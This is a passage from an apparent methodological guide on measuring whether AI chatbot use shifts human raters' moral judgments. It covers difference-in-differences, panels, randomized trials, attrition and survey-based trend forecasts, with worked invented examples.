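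Matching raters on their 2021 ratings as well can create a false effect when the groups started far apart. Suppose that heavy users averaged 50% in 2021 and light users 40%, and the developer pairs people who scored 45%. Those scores were low for heavy users and high for light users, partly by chance. If the correlation between the two rounds is 0.7, the paired heavy users would be expected to average 46.5% in the next round and the light users 43.5%, because of regression to the mean. A 3-point gap would appear even if nobody's views had changed. Matching on the average of several earlier rounds reduces the problem because that average contains less chance variation.

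As with the earlier reweighting, neither method corrects for characteristics the developer didn't record. One may be how readily people try new things, which could affect both their AI use and how their moral views develop.

### How large would a violation have to be?

A developer can state how far from parallel the trends might be and calculate the resulting range of effects, instead of assuming that the trends are exactly parallel. Rambachan and Roth published the best-known method for this in 2023.

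One version uses the departures from parallel trends seen before AI arrived to limit how large later ones can be. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026), a health-care study that applies the method, explains its setting *M*. At *M* = 0, trends are exactly parallel. At *M* = 1, later departures can be as large as the largest earlier one, and at *M* = 2, twice as large. If the largest earlier departure was 0.4 points in a year, *M* = 1 allows 2 points over five years, in either direction. Ignoring sampling error, the effect on heavy users is then between 3 and 7 points. At *M* = 2 it is between 1 and 9, and from *M* = 2.5 upward the range includes zero.

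A second version limits how sharply the difference in trends can bend. As *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes, *M* = 0 here means that the earlier difference continues in a straight line. In the example, that is the calculation that gave 3 points. If the yearly difference can also grow or shrink by up to 0.1 points each year, the extra departure after five years is at most

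0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 1.5 points

and the effect lies between 1.5 and 4.5 points. If it can change by 0.2 points each year, the range reaches zero.

These calculations show how badly the assumption would have to fail before the AI effect disappeared, but not how badly it actually failed. As *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) points out, the user of the method specifies the possible violations. The developer should set limits on these violations before it sees the result, or it will be tempted to stop at the last value that still supports the conclusion it wants.

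*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) also objects that bounds based on earlier trends can make a result look secure when other evidence points to a different answer. Suppose neither group's average had moved before 2021. The first version then has no earlier departure to scale up, so it gives 5 points whatever the value of *M*. But the light users' average has since risen by 2 points, and the right estimate depends on why. If some event caused this rise and affected both groups, 5 points is right. If the event affected only light users, heavy users would have stayed at 40% without AI, and AI's effect on them was 7 points. If the light users' rise was spillover, AI caused the pool's entire 5-point rise.

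Earlier trends can't show spillover from chatbots, because chatbots were not yet widely used. To look for spillover, the developer could compare light users who live or work with heavy users to light users who don't. A larger rise in the first group would be consistent with spillover, although people who live together often share opinions for other reasons.

### Recruiting and keeping a low-exposure panel

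A developer that has no ratings from light users in 2021 can't collect them now, but it can start a panel for future comparisons. The panel should judge the anchor items soon, while its members still have little exposure to AI.

Online marketplaces can supply some of these people. In Li and colleagues' study, 63 of the 960 participants had never used a generative AI tool. At that rate, a developer would have to screen about 6,100 people to find 400 non-users. Prolific is large enough for this, since Sehgal and colleagues counted 101,954 active workers there in the United States. The recruitment notice shouldn't mention AI, because doing so might put off non-users. Screening questions can ask about AI along with other technology.

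Recruiting by post reaches a broader group, and the Pew panel that Gottfried and colleagues surveyed is a useful model. Pew draws addresses at random from a postal database, sends a letter with a small advance payment, and invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. About 12% respond to the recruitment survey, and 74% of those Pew then invites to the panel agree to join. If half of respondents use chatbots, as in the general population, a developer would need to write to roughly 9,000 households to recruit 400 non-users. Pew interviews some members by telephone and pays $5 to $15 per survey, with more for harder-to-reach groups. A low-exposure panel would need similar arrangements, because an online-only panel would miss many non-users.

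Panel members should never rate model output or use a tool that displays AI suggestions. The developer should ask about their AI use in every round and keep those who start using AI. Dropping them would gradually shrink the panel to the people who resist AI most strongly. Keeping them also lets the developer compare their ratings from before and after they started.

### How long such a group can last

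The pool of non-users is shrinking. The detailed tables in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) show that the share of US adults who say they use ChatGPT has grown. Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026, so the latest increase is less certain than the earlier ones.

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
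| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

In a Pew survey, 21% of people who didn't use chatbots said they were at least somewhat likely to start in the next 12 months. If 21% of the remaining non-users did start each year, their share of US adults would fall from about 51% in 2026 to 25% in 2029. People don't always predict their own behaviour well, but these answers suggest that a low-exposure group could last for several more years. The group could include young people too, since about a third of the youngest adults still don't use chatbots and growth in use among them has slowed.

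A group with no AI exposure is already much harder to find. Only 30% of US adults say they don't read AI search summaries, and some of them use chatbots. Others encounter AI features in office software or text written with AI, often without noticing.

Low-exposure raters are easier to find in other countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, with national rates as high as 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. These figures understate exposure because they leave out AI built into other software, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes. But if most of the heavy users recruited live in one country and most of the light users in another, the developer can't separate AI's effect from national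 changes in moral opinion.

### Can people who avoid AI stand in for everyone else?

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without AI, users' moral views would have changed by the same amount as non-users' views, even if the two groups held different views to begin with. This assumption is more plausible for some non-users than for others. A person who refuses to use AI on principle may follow public arguments about technology closely and react to them strongly. Someone who has never needed a chatbot may have more in common with the average user, at least among people of the same age.

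The developer can check whether the choice of non-users matters by dividing its light users by their reasons for avoiding or not needing AI. Suppose 200 of the 400 avoid AI on principle and rose by 1 point, while the other 200 see no need for it and rose by 3. Using the first group as the comparison gives an estimate of 6 points for heavy users, and using the second gives 4, so AI's share is 3.6 or 2.4 points. If the developer has good reason to think heavy users would have changed more than the first group but less than the second, the true effect should lie between the two estimates. Roth and colleagues describe methods that use comparison groups in this way. Even if the two estimates agree, both could be wrong, because spillover may have affected the two groups equally.

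As more people take up AI, the remaining non-users will probably become less typical. A comparison that is reasonable in 2026 may not be in 2030, even if the developer still has 400 non-users.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to their moral views. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*, and it avoids the problem that people choose their own exposure. In spring 2023, for example, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky, cited by Savoldi and colleagues, found that programmers' output in Italy fell and then recovered as users found ways around the block.

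A developer that had raters in both Italy and Spain could compare how their judgments changed during the suspension, but the comparison would have very little power. If 20% of the Italian raters had been using ChatGPT, half of them stopped, and stopping removed a 5-point effect, the Italian average would fall by 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 points. With the same spread of individual changes as before, the developer would need about 7,600 raters in each country for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

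Even these assumptions are generous, because people who lose access to a chatbot keep the opinions they formed while using it. The suspension could show whether AI's influence fades when people stop using it, but not what years of use had done. It also affected only one country, and Roth and colleagues note that standard methods can perform poorly when few groups receive the treatment. Other Italian news in April could also have moved the ratings, including the public argument about privacy that surrounded the suspension.

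Longer differences in access would be more useful. An employer might give one office a chatbot a year before another because of how its software contracts happened to expire. If the developer had raters in both offices, it could compare all of them according to when their office got access, whether or not they personally used the chatbot. If use differed by 40 percentage points between the offices and ratings rose by 2 points more in the first, the effect per user would be

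2 / 0.4 = 5 points

The calculation requires that early access affected ratings only through AI use, and only among the people who used the chatbot. The second condition could fail if colleagues talk to each other. In that case the 2-point difference could still be an effect of giving the office a chatbot, but dividing it by 0.4 would overstate the effect on each user.

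## Following the same raters and assigning exposure at random

In the invented example, the developer has ratings from 2021 and 2026. It can show that heavy AI users changed more than light users, but not whether a heavy user's judgments changed before or after that person first used a chatbot. It also can't tell whether a changed verdict will last. For that, it needs more rounds of ratings from the same people. It can also assign AI exposure at random instead of relying on raters' own choices, so that two groups differ in AI use only because of the assignment and chance.

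### What a panel adds

A *panel* is a set of people who answer the same questions repeatedly. Comparing only people who answered in every round removes composition change, even in traits the developer never recorded, such as religion.

Extra rounds also show when each rater changed. Suppose one rater became more lenient in 2022 and another in 2025, and both started using a chatbot in 2024. The two could have given the same ratings as each other in 2021 and again in 2026, but only the second rater's change could be an effect of their own chatbot use.

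Panel members still grow older and follow the news, so a panel doesn't remove organic change. The developer has to compare members with more AI exposure to members with less.

### A schedule for the rounds

A developer that starts a panel now could use a schedule like this invented one.

| When | Who rates | What the round is for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | First group of 1,000 | First starting round |
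| February 2027 | First group | Second starting round, to measure ordinary fluctuation |
| August 2027, then every six months | First group | Regular rounds, with questions about AI use |
| January 2028, then every January | A fresh group of 500, which then follows the same schedule | Comparison with people who have answered before |

The two starting rounds give each rater a baseline, although many raters will already have used AI by then. Averaging the two rounds reduces regression to the mean, and the difference between them shows how much ratings change in a month when little else has happened.

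Rounds that are too close together leave little time for views to change. *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture* (Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues, 2021) lists its three-month gap as a limitation for this reason. But if rounds are years apart, the developer can't tell whether a change came before or after a rater began using AI. Six months is a compromise. Short monthly questions about AI use would show more precisely when each rater started, without making anyone judge more cases.

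The 400 anchor items also need a rota, because raters who see the same cases every six months will start to remember their answers. The developer could divide the cases into eight sets of 50. Each rater judges the same set in every round, which shows whether a changed verdict on a particular case lasts. They also judge a second set that changes each time, so its cases don't return for three and a half years. Different raters start with different sets, so every round uses all 400 cases. If ratings on the repeated set change less than ratings on the rotating ones, raters are probably repeating their earlier answers.

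### Lining raters up by the date they started

Raters start using AI at different times. In an *event study*, the researcher lines them up by starting date instead of by calendar year, and then looks at how their judgments moved before and after it. The comparison is a series of difference-in-differences estimates, one for each round:

effect after *k* rounds = change among new users since their last round before starting − change over the same dates among raters who have not yet started

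In the invented figures below, the averages are percentages of "acceptable" verdicts.

| | 12 months before | 6 months before | Last round before starting | 6 months after | 12 months after | 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 40 | 40.5 | 41 | 43 | 44.5 | 45 |
| Not yet started | 42 | 42.5 | 43 | 43.5 | 44 | 44.5 |
| Difference in change since the last round before starting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

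Both groups were becoming more lenient by half a point every six months. After the new users started using AI, their leniency grew faster for a year and then returned to the common pace. One would expect this pattern if AI's effect built up and then levelled off. If the gap between the groups had begun to open a year before any of the new users started, something else would have caused at least part of it.

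Every column must include the same raters. Raters who started recently have no 18-month result yet, so if a developer used everyone available, the 18-month column would include only early starters. A difference between the 6-month and 18-month columns could then exist only because the columns include different people.

An event study can't rule out other causes that begin when a rater starts using the chatbot. People often start using AI because something in their life has changed, such as their job, and new colleagues may also influence their moral views. The developer should ask new users why they started and repeat the analysis without those who mention such a change.

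As non-users become rarer, the developer could instead line up existing users by a later event, such as the month they first asked a chatbot for moral advice or started a job rating its answers.

### Lasting change and passing change

When people answer the same question differently two years apart, they may have changed their minds for good or may just be fluctuating around a settled view. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, worked out how to tell the two apart with three rounds. If changes last, a person's second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If people return to a settled view, the first two answers are equally good guides. The researchers estimated where each question lies between these extremes:

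expected third answer = *a* + *b* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

Here *b* measures how predictable people's answers are overall. A *φ* of 0.5 means changes don't last, and a *φ* near 1 means they do.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, using data from people interviewed three times over four years. For 75 of the measures, about 40%, they found no evidence of lasting change. Most values of *φ* lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

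One question was whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had merely been fluctuating, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again the third time. But 147 did, and the researchers concluded that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had changed their minds for good. By the same method, they estimated lasting change at below 1% for most questions and no higher than 5% for any.

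That calculation probably gives too low a figure. If *x* people changed for good, only the remaining 257 − *x* should split evenly, so

147 = *x* + (257 − *x*) / 2

and *x* is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. The same correction would double the other percentages, but most would still be under 2%.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, where answers showed lasting change during years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. On a few other questions, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change. This matters for a developer because it means adults' moral views can change permanently without AI, particularly when an issue is prominent or the adults are young.

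The average can also shift when *φ* is low. If every rater became more lenient by the same amount, the shift would appear in the constant *a* and leave *φ* unchanged. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) partly addressed this. It treated each question in each of three panels as a separate dataset, 536 in all. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of the datasets and a model of lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. A stricter model, in which neither individuals nor the average changed over the four years, fitted 83% of the datasets acceptably.

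Four years may be too short to see slow change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used 428 measures from six surveys in five countries, some of which had followed people for decades, and found strong support for lasting change in adulthood. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that Lersch's average change was small, only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which is compatible with the earlier results. In their own analysis of 609 measures, they set random fluctuation aside and found that, for the median measure, 9.4% of the remaining variation came from people changing during the survey. The rest came from differences between people that already existed.

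At Lersch's rate, attitudes would shift by 0.035 standard deviations in five years. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, that would raise acceptance from 40% to about 41.4%, even if everyone moved in the same direction. A rise to 45% takes a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations. By this rough comparison, the 5-point rise is large for five years of adult life, but it could happen without any chatbots if opinion on the topic changed as fast as opinion on gay rights did.

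With three or more rounds, the developer can check whether raters who changed their verdicts after starting to use AI kept the new ones. But a lasting change in the ratings may depend on continued exposure. Someone who hears the same argument from a chatbot every week could give the new answer in every round and return to the old one after a month without the chatbot. The developer should therefore keep following raters who stop using AI.

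### Raters who leave

The 1,000 returning raters in the example come from an original pool of 2,500, and their judgments rose by 5 points. The developer doesn't know how the other 1,500 changed. This loss of members, called *attrition*, matters if the people who left changed by a different amount from those who stayed. Returners make up 40% of the pool, so if the leavers didn't change at all, the full pool's change is

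0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 points

and if they changed by 8 points, it is

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 points

The developer considers a change of 0 to 8 points plausible for the leavers, but the ratings don't establish those limits. Without them, leavers who averaged 40% in 2021 could have ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the pool's change could be anything from −22 to 38 points. The developer should therefore state its limits and the reasons for them before it sees the results.

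The developer can compare the leavers' 2021 ratings with those of the returners. Similar ratings would be reassuring, but people with similar starting ratings can still change by different amounts. It would be better to get some of the leavers to rate again. Suppose the developer picks 200 of the 1,500 at random and offers them much higher pay for one more round. If 150 accept and their ratings have risen by 3 points on average, only the other 50 changes in this sample are unknown. With the same limits of 0 and 8 for those 50, the leavers' average change lies between 2.25 and 4.25 points. Before allowing for sampling error, the pool's change then lies between about 3.4 and 4.6 points, which narrows the range from 4.8 points to 1.2.

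Even short studies lose answers this way. Boerstler and colleagues asked each participant to make 600 choices over two weeks, but some missed sessions, and the researchers excluded anyone who made fewer than half. To limit these losses, the developer can keep rounds short, pay a bonus for completing several in a row and stay in touch with raters whose contracts have ended.

Voluntary departures, like dismissals, can cause a change in judgments that looks like an AI effect. For example, if heavy users who are becoming stricter tire of rating chatbot answers and quit, the remaining heavy users will look more lenient.

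### What repeated questions do to the answers

Being in a panel can itself change people's judgments, or at least their answers. Kiley and Vaisey describe two ways this could happen. People may think more about an issue after a survey asks about it and settle on a view they didn't hold before, which adds change to the ratings. Or they may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, which hides any change in their views.

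Comparing AI users with non-users removes the effect of repeated questioning if that effect is the same in both groups. It may not be, because an AI user who is still thinking about a case after the session can ask a chatbot about it, and the panel would then have caused a conversation that otherwise wouldn't have happened. Asking raters whether they discussed any of the cases with another person or an AI would help to detect this.

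The fresh group that joins each January gives a more direct check. Suppose that in January 2029 the people who joined in 2027 accept 47% of the cases, while newcomers accept 44%. Attrition may explain part of the gap. If the people who stayed were already 1 point more lenient in their first round than the whole 2027 group, attrition explains about 1 point, and repeated questioning probably explains the other 2. This assumes that the developer recruited both groups in the same way and from a pool that hasn't changed.

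Small changes in presentation can make old cases harder to recognise. Boerstler and colleagues switched the two patients' left and right positions and shuffled the facts about them. A developer could do the same with paired cases, as long as the 2021 form didn't use a fixed order.

### Three ways to assign exposure

Panel members still choose whether to use AI, however long the panel runs. The short laboratory experiments avoided this problem by randomly assigning single conversations. A developer can randomly assign months of exposure in three ways.

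The cheapest way to assign exposure at random is to keep some raters away from tools and tasks that the developer controls. The developer could randomly assign half of its new raters to spend their first six months judging texts written by people, while the other half judge chatbot answers. Everyone would then move to the ordinary mix of work. This would measure the effect of exposure through the job, although both groups could still use chatbots at home.

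The developer can study private use by paying some raters to give up AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial with 2,895 people who said that ChatGPT was their main AI assistant and that they used it for at least 15 minutes a day. All were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomized among people who had used it for a similar amount and length of time, which kept the treatment and control groups similar in both respects. A browser extension blocked AI websites and recorded the date of each person's first violation. The developer could use this method, but the trial measured loneliness, mood and other aspects of well-being, so it doesn't provide an estimate of moral change.

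Earlier studies of social media also paid people to abstain, and they did measure political views. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and the users' views on policy became less polarised. But in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger six-week trial and found effects on polarisation close to zero. One abstention trial may therefore not be enough to tell whether AI exposure changes moral judgments, since the result can depend on the period and on what people would otherwise have seen.

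Like the suspension of ChatGPT in Italy, abstention trials show only what happens when people stop using AI, so they are best at detecting influence that depends on continuing use. They also exclude people who wouldn't give up AI for the money, and AI may influence those people most. The trials are expensive too, since paying 1,000 people $40 a week to abstain for 12 weeks would cost $480,000.

The third way is to offer free access to a random half of the raters and let everyone decide whether to use it. An offer costs less than abstention, but its effect is harder to calculate.

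### Working out the effect of an offer

In the invented example, the developer recruits 2,000 raters and offers 1,000 of them, chosen at random, a free chatbot subscription. After several months, 80% of the raters who got the offer use AI, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The share of cases accepted is 1 percentage point higher in the group that got the offer.

That 1 point is an average over 1,000 people, but the offer changed the AI use of only some of them. About 600 would have used AI anyway, and about 200 didn't use it despite the offer. Only the remaining 200 took it up because of the offer. If they account for the whole difference, the effect on each of them is

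1 / 0.20 = 5 points

The developer must keep all the raters in the groups it assigned them to. If it moved people who ignored the offer into the comparison group, it would again be comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't. The same rule applies to an abstention trial. If some people break the rules, so that AI use falls from 100% to only 20%, the developer divides the difference in judgments by 0.8, the drop in use.

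The division assumes that the offer affected judgments only by turning non-users into users. A free subscription could also lead the 600 existing users to use AI more, or give them access to a different model. If the offer made each of them 0.5 points more lenient, it would add 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points to the group's average. The effect on the new users would then be (1 − 0.3) / 0.20 = 3.5 points, not 5. The calculation also assumes that the offer discouraged no one from using AI and that raters with the offer didn't influence those without it.

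### Why a sound trial can still be imprecise

Suppose that the residual standard deviation is 10.7 points. This is how much raters' averages still vary after the developer has used their earlier ratings to predict the new ones. The standard error of the 1-point difference is

10.7 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.48 points

which gives a 95% margin of about 0.94. Dividing the difference by 0.20 also divides its margin by 0.20, so the margin for the effect on new users is about 4.7 points. The interval runs from 0.3 to 9.7.

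Random assignment prevents systematic error but doesn't remove chance variation. Here the effect comes from 200 people, while all 2,000 contribute noise. If AI's true effect on those 200 were 5 points, a trial of this size would detect it only about 55% of the time. The estimate from comparing heavy and light users was also 5 points, with a margin of only 1.4, but it depended on parallel trends. That comparison measured the effect of five years on people who chose heavy use, whereas the trial measures the effect of a few months on people who needed a free subscription to start.

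If the developer could make one group use AI and keep the other from using it, the margin would be 0.94 points. An offer that raises AI use by 20 percentage points dilutes the effect fivefold, and the number of raters required grows with the square of the dilution, so the developer would need 25 times as many raters, or 50,000, to get the same margin.

The developer could estimate the effect more precisely with fewer raters by making the offer only to people who don't already use AI. Suppose the 60% were already using AI when the trial began. Excluding them would leave 800 of the same 2,000 people, with 400 in each group. The offer would raise use from 0% to 50%, and the difference in judgments would be 2.5 points. The estimated effect would again be 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 points, but the margin would fall to about 3.0. Averaging several rounds after the offer would reduce the margin further.

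### Trials that last for months

Few researchers have followed moral attitudes for long after a conversation with AI. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, did so for 18 weeks. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued that people should be able to buy and sell kidneys legally. Depending on their group, it argued from overall benefits, moral duties, emotion or a story. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own views instead, which made it possible to rule out answering twice or simply reflecting as the cause of the change.

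All four approaches shifted attitudes at first. After seven weeks, only the story alone still had a detectable effect, but the four approaches taken together still had a detectable effect at 18 weeks. This suggests that a conversation of a few minutes can affect a moral attitude for months. But the number of participants fell from 632 to 350, and people who had enjoyed the conversation may have been more willing to return. The chatbot was also designed to persuade, unlike most chatbots that raters use.

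Other trials assign repeated exposure. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or not, and studied the social consequences. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people that varied how relationship-seeking the model's behavior was. A developer could similarly vary how strongly a chatbot argues for leniency. If judgments moved further as the chatbot argued more strongly, that would be better evidence of influence than a single comparison.

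The trial closest to the developer's question is the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, which is due to run from January to December 2026. Over several months, it tracks how different uses of language models affect people's perceptions, expectations and evaluations of other people. It also examines whether these changes make people more or less willing to help or harm others. The project's page listed no results in July 2026. The results won't directly answer the developer's question, because a person can think less of other people and still judge a white lie as before.

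### What a trial leaves out

If influence builds up over five years, a six-month trial will measure only the beginning. But keeping people away from AI for five years would be hard to justify and probably impossible to enforce.

Exposure before the trial can hide an effect, as in the laboratory experiments. Random assignment makes this earlier exposure similar in both groups but doesn't remove it. The effect would probably be larger among people new to AI, but they are a small and unusual group.

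Trials also miss spillover across a whole society. If spillover has made everyone more lenient by 2 points and personal use adds another 3, even a perfect trial of personal use would detect only 3 of the 5 points AI caused. Assigning whole offices or towns instead of individuals would capture influence between people who know each other, but not influence through national media. It would also require many offices or towns, because people in the same place tend to resemble one another.

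### Consent

These trials could harm raters by changing their moral views, which is the outcome the developer wants to measure. Raters can't easily protect themselves by watching for a change, since most participants in the trolley experiment believed that the advice had made no difference to them. The developer should tell raters before the trial that contact with AI may influence their opinions. It can withhold which way it expects them to shift, to avoid prompting their answers, and disclose the rest after the trial, when it can also let people withdraw their data.

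Raters may also find it hard to refuse the firm that pays them, so participation should not affect their access to other work, and an independent ethics board should review the plan. Some people depend on chatbots to translate or to cope with a disability. An abstention trial should screen them out before assignment, because if they dropped out after the developer told them to abstain, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

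A panel that runs for years needs renewed consent, because the AI tools and the questions about them will change. Raters should be able to decline to share usage logs and still take part. The developer should promise not to train models on the panel's answers, because some raters would object and the anchor items need to stay out of training data.

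## Using long-running surveys to estimate organic change

Some national surveys have asked new samples of people the same moral questions for decades, so they can show how moral opinion was changing before chatbots, which a panel that starts in 2027 can't. The developer can use these surveys to estimate how much of the 5-point rise in the invented example was organic.

### What the surveys show

The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked US adults about abortion, sex, free speech, the death penalty and many other topics since 1972. The World Values Survey covers dozens of countries and asks how justifiable people find acts such as cheating on taxes, but it completed only seven rounds between 1981 and 2022, which gives at most seven data points per country. Every May, Gallup asks Americans whether they personally consider each behaviour on a list "morally acceptable" or "morally wrong", which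 is close to what the developer asks its raters.

Gallup (2026) gives the full series for gay and lesbian relations. In 2001, 40% of US adults called them morally acceptable. The share rose in most years and reached 71% in 2022, then dropped to 64% in 2023 and stood at 62% in 2026. By contrast, the share of Americans who find the death penalty morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2006 to 52% in 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026). A developer therefore has to look up the trend for each topic and can't assume that people become more accepting of everything.

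### Projecting a trend, and a case where it failed

The simplest forecast draws a straight line through the readings from before ChatGPT and extends it. Its 95% prediction interval is

forecast ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

Here *n* is the number of readings, *s* measures how far they scatter around the line, *x* is the year of the forecast and *x̄* is the average year of the readings. The multiplier *t* is about 2 when there are many readings and larger when there are few. The last term under the root grows as the forecast moves further from the data.

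A line fitted to Gallup's 22 readings from 2001 to 2022 rises 1.53 points a year, with a scatter of 1.8 points around it. It predicts 72% for May 2023 and 77% for May 2026, each give or take about 4 points. The actual figures were 8 and 15 points lower.

The breakdown by party suggests that something other than AI caused the 15-point fall in Americans' acceptance, although ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 readings. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that acceptance since 2022 is down 21 points among Republicans and 8 among independents, with no meaningful change among Democrats. It is hard to see why chatbots would have changed Republicans' views so much and Democrats' views hardly at all. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes in those years.

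The interval failed because it allows for scatter around the line but not for a bend in the line. The past accuracy of such forecasts is a better guide to the likely error. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) projected 63 GSS opinions to 2018 using only data from earlier years. Taking the square root of the average squared error gives a typical miss of 2.5 points for forecasts two years ahead, 4.3 for four years and 5.3 for six. Forecasts that assumed no change in opinion did worse at every distance, so past trends carry some information about the future.

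### Changed minds and new generations

National opinion can shift even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Researchers call this *generational replacement*. It can't have contributed to the 5-point rise among the raters, because the same 1,000 people judged the cases in 2021 and 2026. The developer should compare that rise with only the part of the national trend that comes from people changing their views.

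Grouping respondents by birth year separates the two. In this invented example, each figure is the average percentage of "acceptable" answers to survey questions that match the developer's cases.

| | Share of adults, 2011 | Share of adults, 2021 | Acceptance, 2011 | Acceptance, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1960 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Born in 1960 or later | 50% | 70% | 40% | 46% |
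| All adults | 100% | 100% | 35% | 43% |

National acceptance rose by 8 points in ten years, but only by 6 points within each group. The other 2 points came from the growing share of people born later. A developer that used the whole trend of 0.8 points a year would predict a rise of 4 points over five years, but one that used the trend within groups, 0.6 points a year, would predict 3. A developer working with real data should use much narrower groups, because people born later also replace people born earlier within a group as broad as "born in 1960 or later".

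A workforce can keep the same average age and still go through generational replacement if the people in it change. A 30-year-old hired in 2026 was born five years later than a 30-year-old hired in 2021. If a pool has many new raters, the developer should add some of the generational trend back to its estimate of organic change.

Generational replacement and change within individuals can move opinion in opposite directions. Davis, in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, separated the two for 42 GSS questions asked between 1972 and 1989. Overall opinion became more liberal, although people born in the same years became more conservative during the 1970s. Researchers also disagree about which kind of change matters more. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* argues that moral opinion has moved too fast for generational differences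 to explain it, whereas Kiley and Vaisey's panels showed little lasting change in individuals on most questions. Both accounts fit gay rights, where opinion moved quickly and individuals changed their minds. On slower topics, generational replacement may explain more of the trend, and an estimate that includes it could noticeably exaggerate the organic change to expect from returning raters.

### From 5 points to 2

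The developer now matches its cases to survey questions. Two people who haven't seen the new ratings each assign every case to the closest question, and the developer sets aside cases that have no reasonable match. It then weights the trend for each topic by the topic's share of the cases. These invented trends already exclude generational replacement:

| Topic | Share of cases | Rise per year before ChatGPT | Predicted rise, 2021 to 2026 |
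|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and money | 50% | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Sex and family | 25% | 1.6 points | 8 points |
| Crime and punishment | 25% | 0.4 points | 2 points |
| All cases | 100% | 0.6 points | 3 points |

The survey trend predicts 3 of the 5 points, which leaves 2 unexplained. If the margin of error is 2 points for the ratings and 3 for the forecast, and the two errors are independent, the margin for the remainder is

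√(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points

The remainder therefore lies between −1.6 and 5.6 points. That range includes zero, so ordinary change in opinion could explain the whole rise. It also includes the 3-point AI effect estimated by comparing heavy and light users. Hiring more raters would narrow the range only slightly, because the forecast alone has a margin of error of 3 points.

A forecast margin of 3 points is optimistic. Judging by the GSS forecasts, the typical error for one question five years ahead is about 4.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of more than 9. Averaging about ten questions would reduce the margin to 3 if their errors were independent, but a political event can shift opinion on many topics in the same direction. If the errors of any two questions had a correlation of 0.1, the margin could not fall below about 3 points, however many questions the developer averaged.

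The forecast also depends heavily on the topic of sex and family, which makes up a quarter of the cases but accounts for 2 of the 3 predicted points. If opinion on that topic had stopped rising in 2021, the forecast for all cases would be 1 point and the remainder would be 4. Gallup's series on gay and lesbian relations shows that such a stop is quite possible.

The developer can learn more by comparing topics than by looking at the average. If the old trends had continued, acceptance would have risen by about 8 points in cases about sex and family and by 1 point in cases about honesty. If it actually rose by 5 points in both, the average change would be close to the projection but the changes by topic would not, and something other than those trends probably moved the ratings.

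### Too few readings, and too many events

Few surveys repeat their questions as often as Gallup's do. If a series had the same scatter as Gallup's but only five readings, taken every two years from 2010 to 2018, the margin for a 2026 forecast would be about 12 points instead of 4.

A single reading can also mislead. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports drops of six to nine points between 2025 and 2026 for five of the 20 behaviours it tracks, including birth control and gambling, which had held fairly steady for most of the series. Gallup asks roughly 750 people about each behaviour, so the margin of error is 5 points for one reading and about 7 for the difference between two. Some of these drops may therefore be partly due to chance, but five this large in one year are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Either way, a developer whose series ended in an unusual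 year would start its forecast from a level that was too high or too low.

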